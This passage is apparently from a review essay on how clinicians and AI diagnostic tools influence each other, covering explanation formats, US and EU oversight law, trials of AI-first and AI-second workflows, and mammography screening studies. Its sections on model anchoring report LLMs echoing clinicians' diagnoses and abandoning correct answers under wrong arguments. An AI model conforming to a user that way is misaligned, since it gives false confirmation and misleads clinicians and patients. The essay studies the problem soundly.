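In a 2023 follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube and colleagues showed physicians X-rays accompanied by a written finding and diagnosis, with or without a mark on the relevant area of the image. The marks improved the performance of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.66%, which was statistically significant, and that of radiologists by 3.41%, which was not.

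The title suggests that only non-specialists benefit. The evidence for this is weak, because the two groups' gains are similar and radiologists had less room to improve. On the hardest case, the marks also seemed to help radiologists considerably. Non-specialists plausibly do gain more, though, because a radiologist who reads a written finding already knows where to look.

But all the advice in this experiment was correct, so a mark would raise physicians' accuracy whether it helped them check the diagnosis or merely persuaded them to accept it. Physicians in internal and emergency medicine rated marked advice as better, but their confidence in their own diagnoses barely changed. If the marks had helped them verify what they saw, one might have expected their confidence to rise.

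### Explanations that make errors more convincing

Researchers have to include wrong advice to tell whether physicians are checking the AI or are just persuaded by it. Prinster, Mahmood and Huang (2024) included wrong advice in a study of 220 physicians, *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*. The AI explained its reading of an X-ray either by drawing a box around the suspicious area or by showing similar images from earlier patients. Healthcare in Europe reported a concern that the boxes may lead physicians to rely too much on the AI. A physician who looks for pneumonia inside the box may see it more readily there and may search the rest of the image less.

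Fluent text carries a similar risk. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* describes a South Korean study in which radiologists consulted an LLM. When the LLM gave a wrong diagnosis with a well-written explanation, radiologists who specialised in that type of imaging resisted it, while the others tended to accept it. In the dermatology experiment, passages that seemed to support an LLM's wrong answers similarly misled physicians. Clinicians can use an explanation to find an error only if they know enough to recognise the faulty claim.

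Reviews of the field can give a more favourable impression. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found 53 studies of systems that displayed explanations or uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported that the displays made the AI easier to interpret and improved diagnostic accuracy. Twenty-two reported that the format mattered, and that some formats added mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much. At least seven studies are in both groups, since the counts add up to 60.

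Both findings can be true of the same explanation. In the 100 invented cases from the start, the AI can correct 20 of the clinician's errors and mislead her on ten right answers. Suppose that without an explanation she accepts half of the corrections and gives up 10% of the right answers. A persuasive explanation then makes her 20 percentage points more willing to accept any advice that contradicts her. Her score goes from

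65 + 10 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.5 = 84

to

65 + 10 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.7 = 86.

With this explanation, the clinician makes fewer errors overall, but she is three times as likely as before to give up a right answer for a wrong one, and no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. If a study reported only her accuracy, the explanation would look like a success. It may even be one for a hospital, if the mistakes it adds are no more dangerous than those it removes, but it would not have made her better at catching the AI's errors.

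Evidence that explanations improve reliance must therefore show that clinicians follow wrong advice less often without rejecting right advice more often. Spitzer and colleagues' step-by-step answers meet this standard when compared with the ranked list, though GPT-4's errors differed between the two formats, but not when compared with a short answer. A stronger experiment would give every group the same right and wrong diagnoses, vary only the explanation, and record each radiologist's initial assessment. It could also test explanations that critique the physician's own answer.

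### What US and EU law assume about checking

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check decision-support software's reasoning helps determine whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from that definition, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The latest version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January.

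Software has to meet four criteria, which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out:

1. It is not intended to analyse medical images or signals.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. Its purpose is to support a health professional, or give them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
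4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

A product like the one in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment would fail the first criterion because it used GPT-4 to read scans, and good explanations could not make up for that. The fourth criterion matters most for software that works from text, such as a chatbot that reads a patient's history and test results.

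According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that software meet the fourth criterion by stating, in the software itself or its labelling, the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and by describing in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The National Law Review adds that the software should provide relevant information about the individual patient and indicate what is unknown. Information about the patient is more useful to a clinician judging a particular answer than a description of how the developers validated the algorithm.

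Another article in the National Law Review reports that, under the 2026 guidance, the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how far the software automates it when judging whether a professional can really review the basis for the software's advice. This is sensible because checking takes time.

In 2026, the FDA also more explicitly allowed software to give a single recommendation, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. Spitzer and colleagues found that radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when it came at the top of a list, which gives some reason to doubt that several options protect a clinician's judgment better than one.

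The fourth criterion has a weakness: it concerns what the software is intended to make possible. A ranked list with a justification for each diagnosis seems to give physicians a basis they can review, yet most radiologists followed the list when its first diagnosis was wrong. Testing whether clinicians catch a product's errors would more directly measure the independence assumed in the law, but it would be expensive, and the result might change with every new version of the model.

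According to Strong and colleagues, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have oversight measures that let people monitor them effectively and intervene. These measures are meant to minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An explanation can contribute to this oversight, but a physician who reads one and still accepts the AI's error has not intervened effectively.

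The duty does not yet apply to AI in medical devices. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and moved the date for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The amendment also allows the European Commission to limit particular requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection.

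The form of the duty may change before then. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) notes that in December 2025 the Commission proposed making the EU's medical device rules the primary framework for these products. If legislators agree, manufacturers may have to rely mainly on those rules to determine what kind of human oversight their systems need.

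## Whether the physician or the AI should give the first opinion

Another way to help physicians check an AI's answer is to change when they see it. Seeing it before they make their own diagnosis can anchor them to it, but seeing it afterward may lead them to defend their diagnosis, as novices seemed to do in the lung-scan experiment. Interest in the order of opinions grew after a trial in which physicians gained almost nothing from having an LLM.

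In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate. The other half had only the usual resources. For each vignette, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then named the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps.

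The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, which is its share of the available points, not the share of diagnoses it got right. Only four of the scale's 19 points were for the final diagnosis and next steps. The other 15 rewarded plausible alternatives and well-chosen evidence, which suits an LLM that writes thorough answers. The 92% also comes from only three runs, with a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand.

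Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians might do better with training in how to write prompts. The physicians in the study had none and could use the chatbot however they liked, so someone who typed in one narrow question never saw the kind of full answer that scored 92%. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether physicians rejected good advice or never got it.

A second trial from the same period, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), had a better result. In it, 92 physicians made decisions about treatment and testing, which often have no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). This time the physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, which scored 43.7%. But the scoring rewarded good suggestions without penalizing bad ones, so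 longer answers tended to score higher. Adjusting for length reduced the difference between the two groups of physicians to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7).

Later findings are also more favourable than those of the 2024 trial. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), reviews published that year found that clinicians with an LLM did better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures, though the size of the benefit varied and publication bias was a serious concern.

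### A system that compares two opinions

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, treated the 2024 result as a design problem. They wrote detailed instructions that turned GPT-4 into a diagnostic partner without retraining it. The system gave five diagnoses in order of likelihood and seven next steps. It could then combine its opinion with the physician's in a table showing whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed each diagnosis, with a brief criticism of each. The physician could then discuss the case with the system.

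The 70 participants were US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and 39 of them were still in training. They had an hour for the same six vignettes as in the 2024 trial, with the same scoring. The researchers compared two workflows:

- With AI as first opinion (27 physicians, 108 cases), the physician pasted in the vignette and saw the AI's analysis before answering. The table combining both opinions was optional.
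- With AI as second opinion (43 physicians, 146 cases), the physician answered with conventional resources, then pasted in the vignette and her answers. She saw the AI's analysis followed by the table, and had to revise or keep her answers.

The researchers reminded everyone that the system could make mistakes. One physician in the AI-first group noticed that its output described a patient as having a fever, although the vignette gave a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), below the usual threshold. The physician pointed this out, and the system's reply acknowledged the error.

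### Scores, times and cases that got worse

| | Conventional resources | AI as second opinion | AI as first opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Gain over conventional resources | – | 6.8 points | 9.9 points |
| 95% confidence interval | – | 4.0 to 9.6 | 4.7 to 15.0 |
| Average time per case | Not reported | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |

Physicians did better in both workflows than with conventional resources. The AI alone scored between 87% and 90% (the paper gives several figures). This did not differ significantly from the score of either group with AI, so there is no evidence that the physicians improved on the AI's own answers.

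The 3-point gap between the workflows was not significant, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also reports that accuracy improved substantially whether physicians used an AI during their own reasoning or after it.

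On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16). These decisions matter most to a patient, but they account for only four of the 19 points in each case, so the difference is about a third of a point per case. It was also one of several secondary outcomes, and the statistical test treated cases from the same physician as independent. The result justifies another trial, but it is too weak to favor the AI-first order yet.

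The AI-first group was 57 seconds faster per case, but this difference was not significant either. Six physicians in the AI-second group had not followed the instructions on every case, for example by pasting in the vignette without their answers. Excluding those six widened the gap to 92 seconds and made it significant, but removing people from only one group undermines the randomisation. The AI-second group would likely take longer anyway, since they had to answer and then reconsider.

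AI advice sometimes made answers worse. In the AI-second group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. These counts total 147, one more than the 146 cases in the analysis. The changes add up to 102 points gained and 13 lost. Eleven of the 12 drops were a single point, which could mean that the physician replaced the exact diagnosis with a vaguer one. Some drops may also reflect inconsistent grading.

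A score is also a poor measure of harm. Everett and colleagues note that a safety assessment would have to estimate how often advice makes decisions worse and how badly this could harm patients. Physicians' own impressions would not help much, because nearly all the physicians (96% and 97% in the two groups) agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses.

### How far the design supports these results

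No group worked without AI throughout. The 75% for conventional resources comes from the AI-second group's own first answers, so the group's 6.8-point gain is a before-and-after difference. It includes anything the physicians would have gained from a second look without AI. They might also have put less effort into their first answers because they knew the AI's would follow. Any such effect was probably small, since physicians without an LLM scored almost the same (74%) on the same vignettes in the 2024 trial.

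The baseline for the AI-first group came from different physicians, so the comparison depends on the two groups being alike. The researchers randomised whole online sessions, each with up to five physicians. There may have been as few as 15 sessions for the 70 physicians, so the groups could differ by chance much more than if each physician had been randomised individually. For example, 56% of the AI-first group came from one Boston hospital, compared with 35% of the AI-second group. The main analysis accounted for differences between physicians but not between sessions, so its confidence intervals may be too narrow.

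Everett and colleagues credit the gains to the collaborative design, because GPT-4 alone did about equally well in the 2024 trial and in theirs. But their participants had more experience with AI, with 39% using it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. A facilitator also showed everyone how to paste in the whole vignette, so physicians saw a full analysis of each case. Ordinary ChatGPT might have helped as much after the same demonstration. In the AI-second group, 14 of the 43 physicians never conversed with the system beyond the required input, yet all 14 changed something in their answers, so conversation doesn't explain their changes.

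The two workflows differed in more than their order. The table combining both opinions appeared automatically only in the AI-second group. More importantly, the AI in that group received the physician's answers before it gave its own.

### Anchoring in both directions

Physicians who see the AI's opinion first may anchor on it. Everett and colleagues think this made the advice more persuasive in the AI-first group, and they cite earlier radiology research that found such an effect. Their trial could not measure the effect because physicians in that group never recorded an initial assessment.

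When the physician goes first, the AI may anchor on her opinion. GPT-4's instructions were to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the researchers suspected from the transcripts that it had not. They sampled 29 cases from each group, covering two of the six vignettes, and compared the AI's output with the answers of physicians in the AI-second group.

The AI's output included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen the physician's answers, and in 3% (one case out of 29) when it had not. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

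An LLM generates its answer from all the text it is given, so a physician's diagnoses can still influence it even if it is told to disregard them. If she gives three diagnoses and the AI's list of five includes them all, only two are new to her, and she may mistake the repetition for independent agreement. If all her diagnoses are wrong, this can produce the shared error that Rosenbacke calls "false confirmation", even when the AI would have been right without her input.

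### What clinicians' input did to 21 model settings

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this influence on a larger scale. They used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight LLMs in 21 settings, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each analysed every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

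- with no clinician's input
- with an expert's list of diagnoses, which included the right one, and appropriate next steps
- with the same list minus the right diagnosis, and next steps that an inexperienced clinician might wrongly propose.

The expert input made the models include the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this gain came from copying, since the answer was on the expert's list. The misleading input made them include it 5.4 points less often, but the effect varied greatly across models. Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing, while GPT-4o lost 29.8 points.

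These losses occur when a physician most needs a second opinion. GPT-5 without its reasoning mode included the right diagnosis 75.5% of the time alone and 65.1% of the time after the misleading input. So in 100 cases where the physician's list lacks the right diagnosis, GPT-5 would supply it in about 10 fewer of them if it had seen the list. Both rates might be lower in practice, because the cases that physicians miss are probably harder than average.

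Lopez and colleagues also used GPT-4o to reanalyse real physicians' answers from the Everett trial. The proportion of outputs that shared at least three diagnoses with the physician rose from 8.3% to 79.4% when the model was given the physician's answers. The 48% in the original sample of 29 cases is therefore unlikely to have been due to chance.

In another experiment, a simulated clinician disputed each model's diagnosis, arguing for the right one if the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one if the model was right. The results can be read as a RAIR and an RSR for the AI, with the clinician as its adviser.

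| Model | Accepted a right argument when wrong | Kept the right diagnosis against a wrong argument | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 3.0% | 1.03 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 54.3% | 1.41 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26.3% | 93.8% | 1.20 |

GPT-4o changed its diagnosis in response to nearly every argument, right or wrong, so if it switches to a physician's view, that is almost no evidence that she is right. GPT-5 with reasoning rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis, which makes it seem safer, but it also rejected most valid corrections. It was worse at distinguishing good arguments from bad ones than the version without reasoning, although the cases it initially got wrong may also have been harder.

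When the researchers added a statement to the prompt that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning, three models included the right diagnosis at least about as often after misleading input as they did alone, and they still benefited from expert input. Software could add this statement automatically, which would be more reliable than waiting for physicians to express doubt, since many do not feel it when they are wrong. However, GPT-5 still repeated many of the clinician's most dangerous suggestions.

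For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians get the AI's independent list before entering their own reasoning. This prevents the physician from influencing the AI, but the AI can still influence the physician. Software could avoid both problems by having the AI analyse the case first and hiding the result until the physician has recorded her assessment. Everett and colleagues didn't test this or an equivalent arrangement, so their trial can't show whether the AI-second group did slightly worse because physicians stuck to their own answers or because those answers had weakened the AI's advice.

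In a clinic, it would be difficult to make the AI's opinion fully independent of the physician's. A vignette gives the AI all the findings, whereas a real patient's record depends on which questions the physician asked and which tests she ordered. Her suspicions may therefore influence an AI that reads the record, even if she never states a diagnosis.

### How worse advice could reverse the ranking

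The AI in the Everett trial scored well above the 75% that physicians scored unaided, so a workflow that led physicians to follow it more would usually raise their scores. The same workflow could lower their scores if the AI were less accurate.

Suppose that physicians who see the AI's opinion first accept 80% of its corrections, but keep only 50% of the right answers they would have given alone when the AI contradicts them. Suppose also that those who see it second accept 60% of the corrections and keep 80% of their contradicted right answers. The table applies these invented rates to the 100 cases used earlier and to 100 cases with a worse AI.

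| | AI right in 85 cases | AI right in 65 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | 50 |
| Only the physician right | 10 | 25 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 15 |
| Neither right | 5 | 10 |
| Physician alone | 75 | 75 |
| AI as first opinion | 86 | 74.5 |
| AI as second opinion | 85 | 79 |

The order hardly matters with the better AI. With the worse one, physicians score slightly below their unaided score if the AI gives its opinion first, but still improve if it goes second. At these rates, putting the AI first gains 0.2 of a case for each case where the AI could correct a physician's mistake, and loses 0.3 for each case where it could mislead a physician who would have been right. Putting the AI first therefore comes out ahead only if the first kind of case outnumbers the second by more than three to two.

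Real rates might be quite different, and the calculation ignores that the AI may anchor on the physician's opinion, which would reduce the number of corrections in the AI-second workflow. To find the actual ranking, researchers would need to test both workflows with the same mix of right and wrong advice.

A trial from before LLMs suggests that early advice has a benefit that vignettes can hide. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, 297 general practitioners diagnosed nine simulated patients and had to request most of the information themselves. Some saw a list of possible diagnoses before they began asking questions. Others gave a diagnosis first, then saw which alternatives they could not yet rule out. Compared with no support, the early list raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 31% (confidence interval 3% to 66%), while late support raised them by 10%, which was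 not significant. The intervals overlap considerably, so the trial gives stronger evidence that early suggestions help than that they work better than late ones.

An early list might help by prompting a physician to ask about something she would otherwise have ignored. In the Everett trial, the vignette already included the answers to all such questions. A wrong early list, however, could send her looking for the wrong disease.

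Late advice may also be harder to accept for social reasons. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians, argues that late advice makes contradictions more obvious and can threaten senior experts, whose standing depends on making their own decisions. But late advice has a practical advantage where clinicians already write down their plans, as in two Nigerian clinics where an AI commented on draft care plans for real patients.

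### Faster diagnoses without better accuracy

A recent trial in rheumatology, the field of joint and autoimmune diseases, tested what happens when an LLM is no more accurate than the physicians using it. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on the preprint by Johannes Knitza and colleagues. They randomised 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, to diagnose three published cases with or without Prof. Valmed, an LLM approved for medical use in the European Union.

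The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases with the tool and 35.0% without it. The tool alone also scored 33.3%. Physicians included the right diagnosis among their three candidates more often with the tool (49.2% against 39.2%), but this difference was not significant. They averaged 94 seconds per case with the tool and 206 without it.

The physicians with the tool had also given an assessment before using it, when their accuracy was 22% and their average confidence was 39%. With the tool, accuracy rose to 33% and confidence to 57%, so their overconfidence grew from 17 percentage points to 24. Confidence also exceeded accuracy in the control group.

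These figures show why it is risky to use a group's own first answers as the baseline. By that measure, Prof. Valmed raised accuracy by 11 points, but physicians in the control group did just as well with conventional resources. The Everett trial is less vulnerable because its physicians had already used conventional resources for their first answers, but it too lacked a control group that reconsidered its answers without AI.

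The value of the time saved depends on what the physicians stopped doing. Knitza and colleagues found signs of substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance, so physicians may have saved some of that time by checking less. Other trials suggest that better answers can take longer. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025), an earlier trial that also involved Knitza, students with an LLM were significantly more accurate than those without one and also outperformed the LLM alone.

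| Trial | Effect of the LLM on scores | Time per case with and without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | No significant change | 519 and 565 seconds (medians) |
| Treatment and testing decisions | Higher | 802 and 690 seconds |
| Roemer and colleagues | Higher | 505 and 287 seconds |
| Prof. Valmed | No significant change | 94 and 206 seconds |

In the two trials where the LLM improved scores, the people using it took longer. But the four trials differed in their tasks and participants, so comparing them cannot show that the extra time caused the improvement. In the trial of treatment and testing decisions, adjusting for time reduced the LLM's advantage only from 6.5 points to 5.4, so the extra time cannot explain most of the gain.

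The rheumatology trial used only three cases, all of uncommon diseases, and Prof. Valmed might do better on ordinary patients. But a clinic that adopted it for its speed would need to know whether physicians still catch its mistakes in 94 seconds. Only 36% of those who used it said mistakes were easy to fix.

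## AI in breast cancer screening

Most of the experiments so far gave each clinician a few dozen cases at most, chosen by the researchers. Breast cancer screening offers evidence from ordinary work with hundreds of thousands of women. Screening is unusual because nearly everyone a radiologist examines is healthy. In the screening datasets covered by the systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, between 0.64% and 1.22% of women had cancer.

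European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram. In Germany, the two read it independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second radiologist can see the first one's conclusion.

Double reading finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023). But it is labour-intensive, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Some cancers are still found only between screenings. These interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, and in about 20% to 30% of them, the earlier mammogram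 already showed highly suspicious signs.

Screening programmes have added AI to this process in three main ways:

- **Marks.** The software marks suspicious areas on the mammogram while the radiologist reads it.
- **Allocation of readers.** The software gives each mammogram a risk score, which decides whether one or two radiologists read it.
- **An alert after dismissal.** The radiologist reads the mammogram first. An alert appears only if she judges it normal and the software rates it highly suspicious.

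### Older computer-aided detection

Marks are the oldest of the three. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection software for mammograms in 1998. Fewer than 5% of practices adopted it at first, but use grew quickly once Medicare began paying extra for it, according to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*. By 2008, US radiologists were using it for 74% of mammograms.

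The software performed poorly in routine use. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a study by Fenton and colleagues of US facilities between 1998 and 2002, in which the software lowered radiologists' overall accuracy. A study published in 2011 found that the software increased recalls without helping to find more of the cancers.

One likely reason is that the software marked most mammograms from women without cancer. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women who later developed an interval cancer. The software marked the site of the cancer in 16 of the 31 (52%), but it also marked 73 of the 89 mammograms without cancer (82%). With the marks, radiologists detected cancer in 42.1% of readings of the cancer cases instead of 32.2%, and recalled 23.9% of the women without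 cancer instead of 16.9%. In a screening programme with six cancers per 1,000 women, software like this would mark the mammograms of about 815 healthy women for every three cancers it located. Rechecking every mark would leave radiologists little time for other work, and they would gain nothing from the software if they learned to ignore its marks.

### Wrong ratings at every level of experience

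Newer AI makes fewer false marks, so radiologists have more reason to trust it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested what happens when that trust is misplaced in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI and were sometimes wrong. The ratings used BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is.

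| Radiologists' experience | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Experience reduced the drop but did not prevent it. As in the first Pakistani trial, nobody worked without advice, so the gap does not measure harm alone. A rating one step off counted as wrong even where it would not have changed the woman's care.

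*Automation bias in action*, a later study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tracked the eyes of ten readers from England's screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results for 60 mammograms. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 39%, compared with 71% when they had read the same mammograms alone. This is much better evidence of harm than the gap in the Dratsch experiment, which did not include readings without AI.

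When the AI wrongly marked a healthy woman's mammogram, however, the readers were right more often with the AI than without it (39% against 21%). The software displayed a score with each mark, and many of the scores may have been low. Readers may worry less about an odd-looking area when its score is low. In one published example, a normal mammogram had marks scored at 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who marked something for recall fell from six to two with the AI.

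Eye-tracking showed that when the AI had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47, and each lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences seem too small to fully explain why readers missed almost half of the cancers they had found without the AI. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it.

### MASAI: one reader or two

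The best evidence from working clinics comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that used AI both to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram and to mark suspicious areas. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI-supported group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see the marks, but only after reading the mammogram without them.

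*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. The detection rates in the table come from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
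| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, radiologists made 44% fewer readings with AI than without it (46,345 versus 83,231). The false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, so the trial narrowly met its goal. It shows that using AI with much less reading by radiologists is unlikely to be substantially worse than double reading, but it doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers.

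The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but every additional cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, whether or not finding it early helped the woman. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, or about one for every seven additional cancers found. Most of the other six would presumably have been found at a later screening, or never.

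The position paper argues that the additional detections are beneficial because most were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, though some small cancers grow so slowly that early treatment makes no difference. Screening with AI also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer that had grown beyond an early size (38 against 48), but the researchers presented these counts descriptively and did not claim a significant difference.

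In their interim analysis, Lång and colleagues give some evidence of how radiologists treated the scores. Of 2,875 women with a score of 10, radiologists recalled 416 and found cancer in 208, so they dismissed most of the AI's false alarms. Their instructions were to recall women the software placed in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 189 of these 490 women. They also recalled 259 women with scores of 1 to 7, of whom six had cancer. Some of those recalls were for symptoms the women had reported, but the radiologists clearly did not treat a low score as final.

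### PRAIM: an alert after a normal reading

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues studied the third approach in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). Their study, PRAIM, followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The software, Vara, tagged 56.7% of mammograms as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only if the radiologist judged the mammogram normal. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

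The study was not randomised. Each radiologist chose between the AI software and the usual software for each mammogram. If at least one of a woman's two radiologists used the AI software, she was counted in the AI group.

Some radiologists chose their software based on the tags, reading the mammograms tagged "normal" with the AI software and then switching to their usual software for the rest. They did this because the AI software lacked a synchronised zoom for much of the study, and because annotations made in different programs did not display well together at the consensus conference. As a result, 59.4% of mammograms in the AI group had the "normal" tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The control group therefore had a higher proportion of women who were likely to have cancer, which would make the AI look less useful than it was.

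Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with a statistical model that estimated how likely the radiologists were to use the AI on a given mammogram, based on who they were and whether the mammogram was tagged "normal". Mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without the AI received the most weight, and those read by radiologists who nearly always or never used the AI received little.

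| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in detection and turns a clear increase in recalls into a slight decrease. The raw comparison is unfair, so such a large adjustment is not necessarily wrong, but the headline results depend heavily on the model. The model cannot correct for everything a radiologist noticed before choosing the software. As a check, the researchers ran the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found a difference of 0.8%, which they interpreted as no remaining bias. However, the confidence interval runs from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a bias more than half the size of the main effect is still possible.

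Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which was not a significant difference. More than half of the additional cancers detected may therefore be a condition that some women would never have needed to know about. The researchers expect to learn more from two to three years of follow-up.

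### How often the alert changed a decision

The counts for the alert do not depend on the comparison between groups.

| In the AI group (260,739 women) | Number |
|---|---|
| Mammograms suspicious enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Alerts shown after a radiologist judged the mammogram normal | 2,233 |
| Alerts that changed the radiologist's assessment | 1,077 |
| Women recalled | 541 |
| Cancers found | 204 |

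Radiologists changed their assessment after 48% of the alerts they saw, or about four times per 1,000 women screened. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but this is true only where the other radiologist had also judged the mammogram normal.

Because the alert follows an initial assessment, we can partly calculate RAIR and RSR. If none of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer, then 2,029 alerts were false alarms, and radiologists rejected 1,156 of them, for an RSR of 57%. This is lower than the novices' 67% in the lung-scan experiment. By this measure, the radiologists in PRAIM followed wrong advice quite readily.

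However, accepting an alert only sent the mammogram to a consensus conference. Of the 873 false alarms that radiologists accepted, 536 did not lead to a recall and 337 did. Accepting doubtful advice is reasonable when the only immediate consequence is that colleagues also review the mammogram, so the low RSR may reflect sensible caution.

RAIR cannot be calculated without knowing how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts concerned real cancers. Nineteen percent of the accepted alerts did. If the rate was the same among the rejected alerts, they included 219 cancers, and the radiologists did no better than chance at choosing which alerts to accept. If the rejected alerts included only 20 cancers, RAIR would be 91%.

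### Why readers who can be misled still find more cancers

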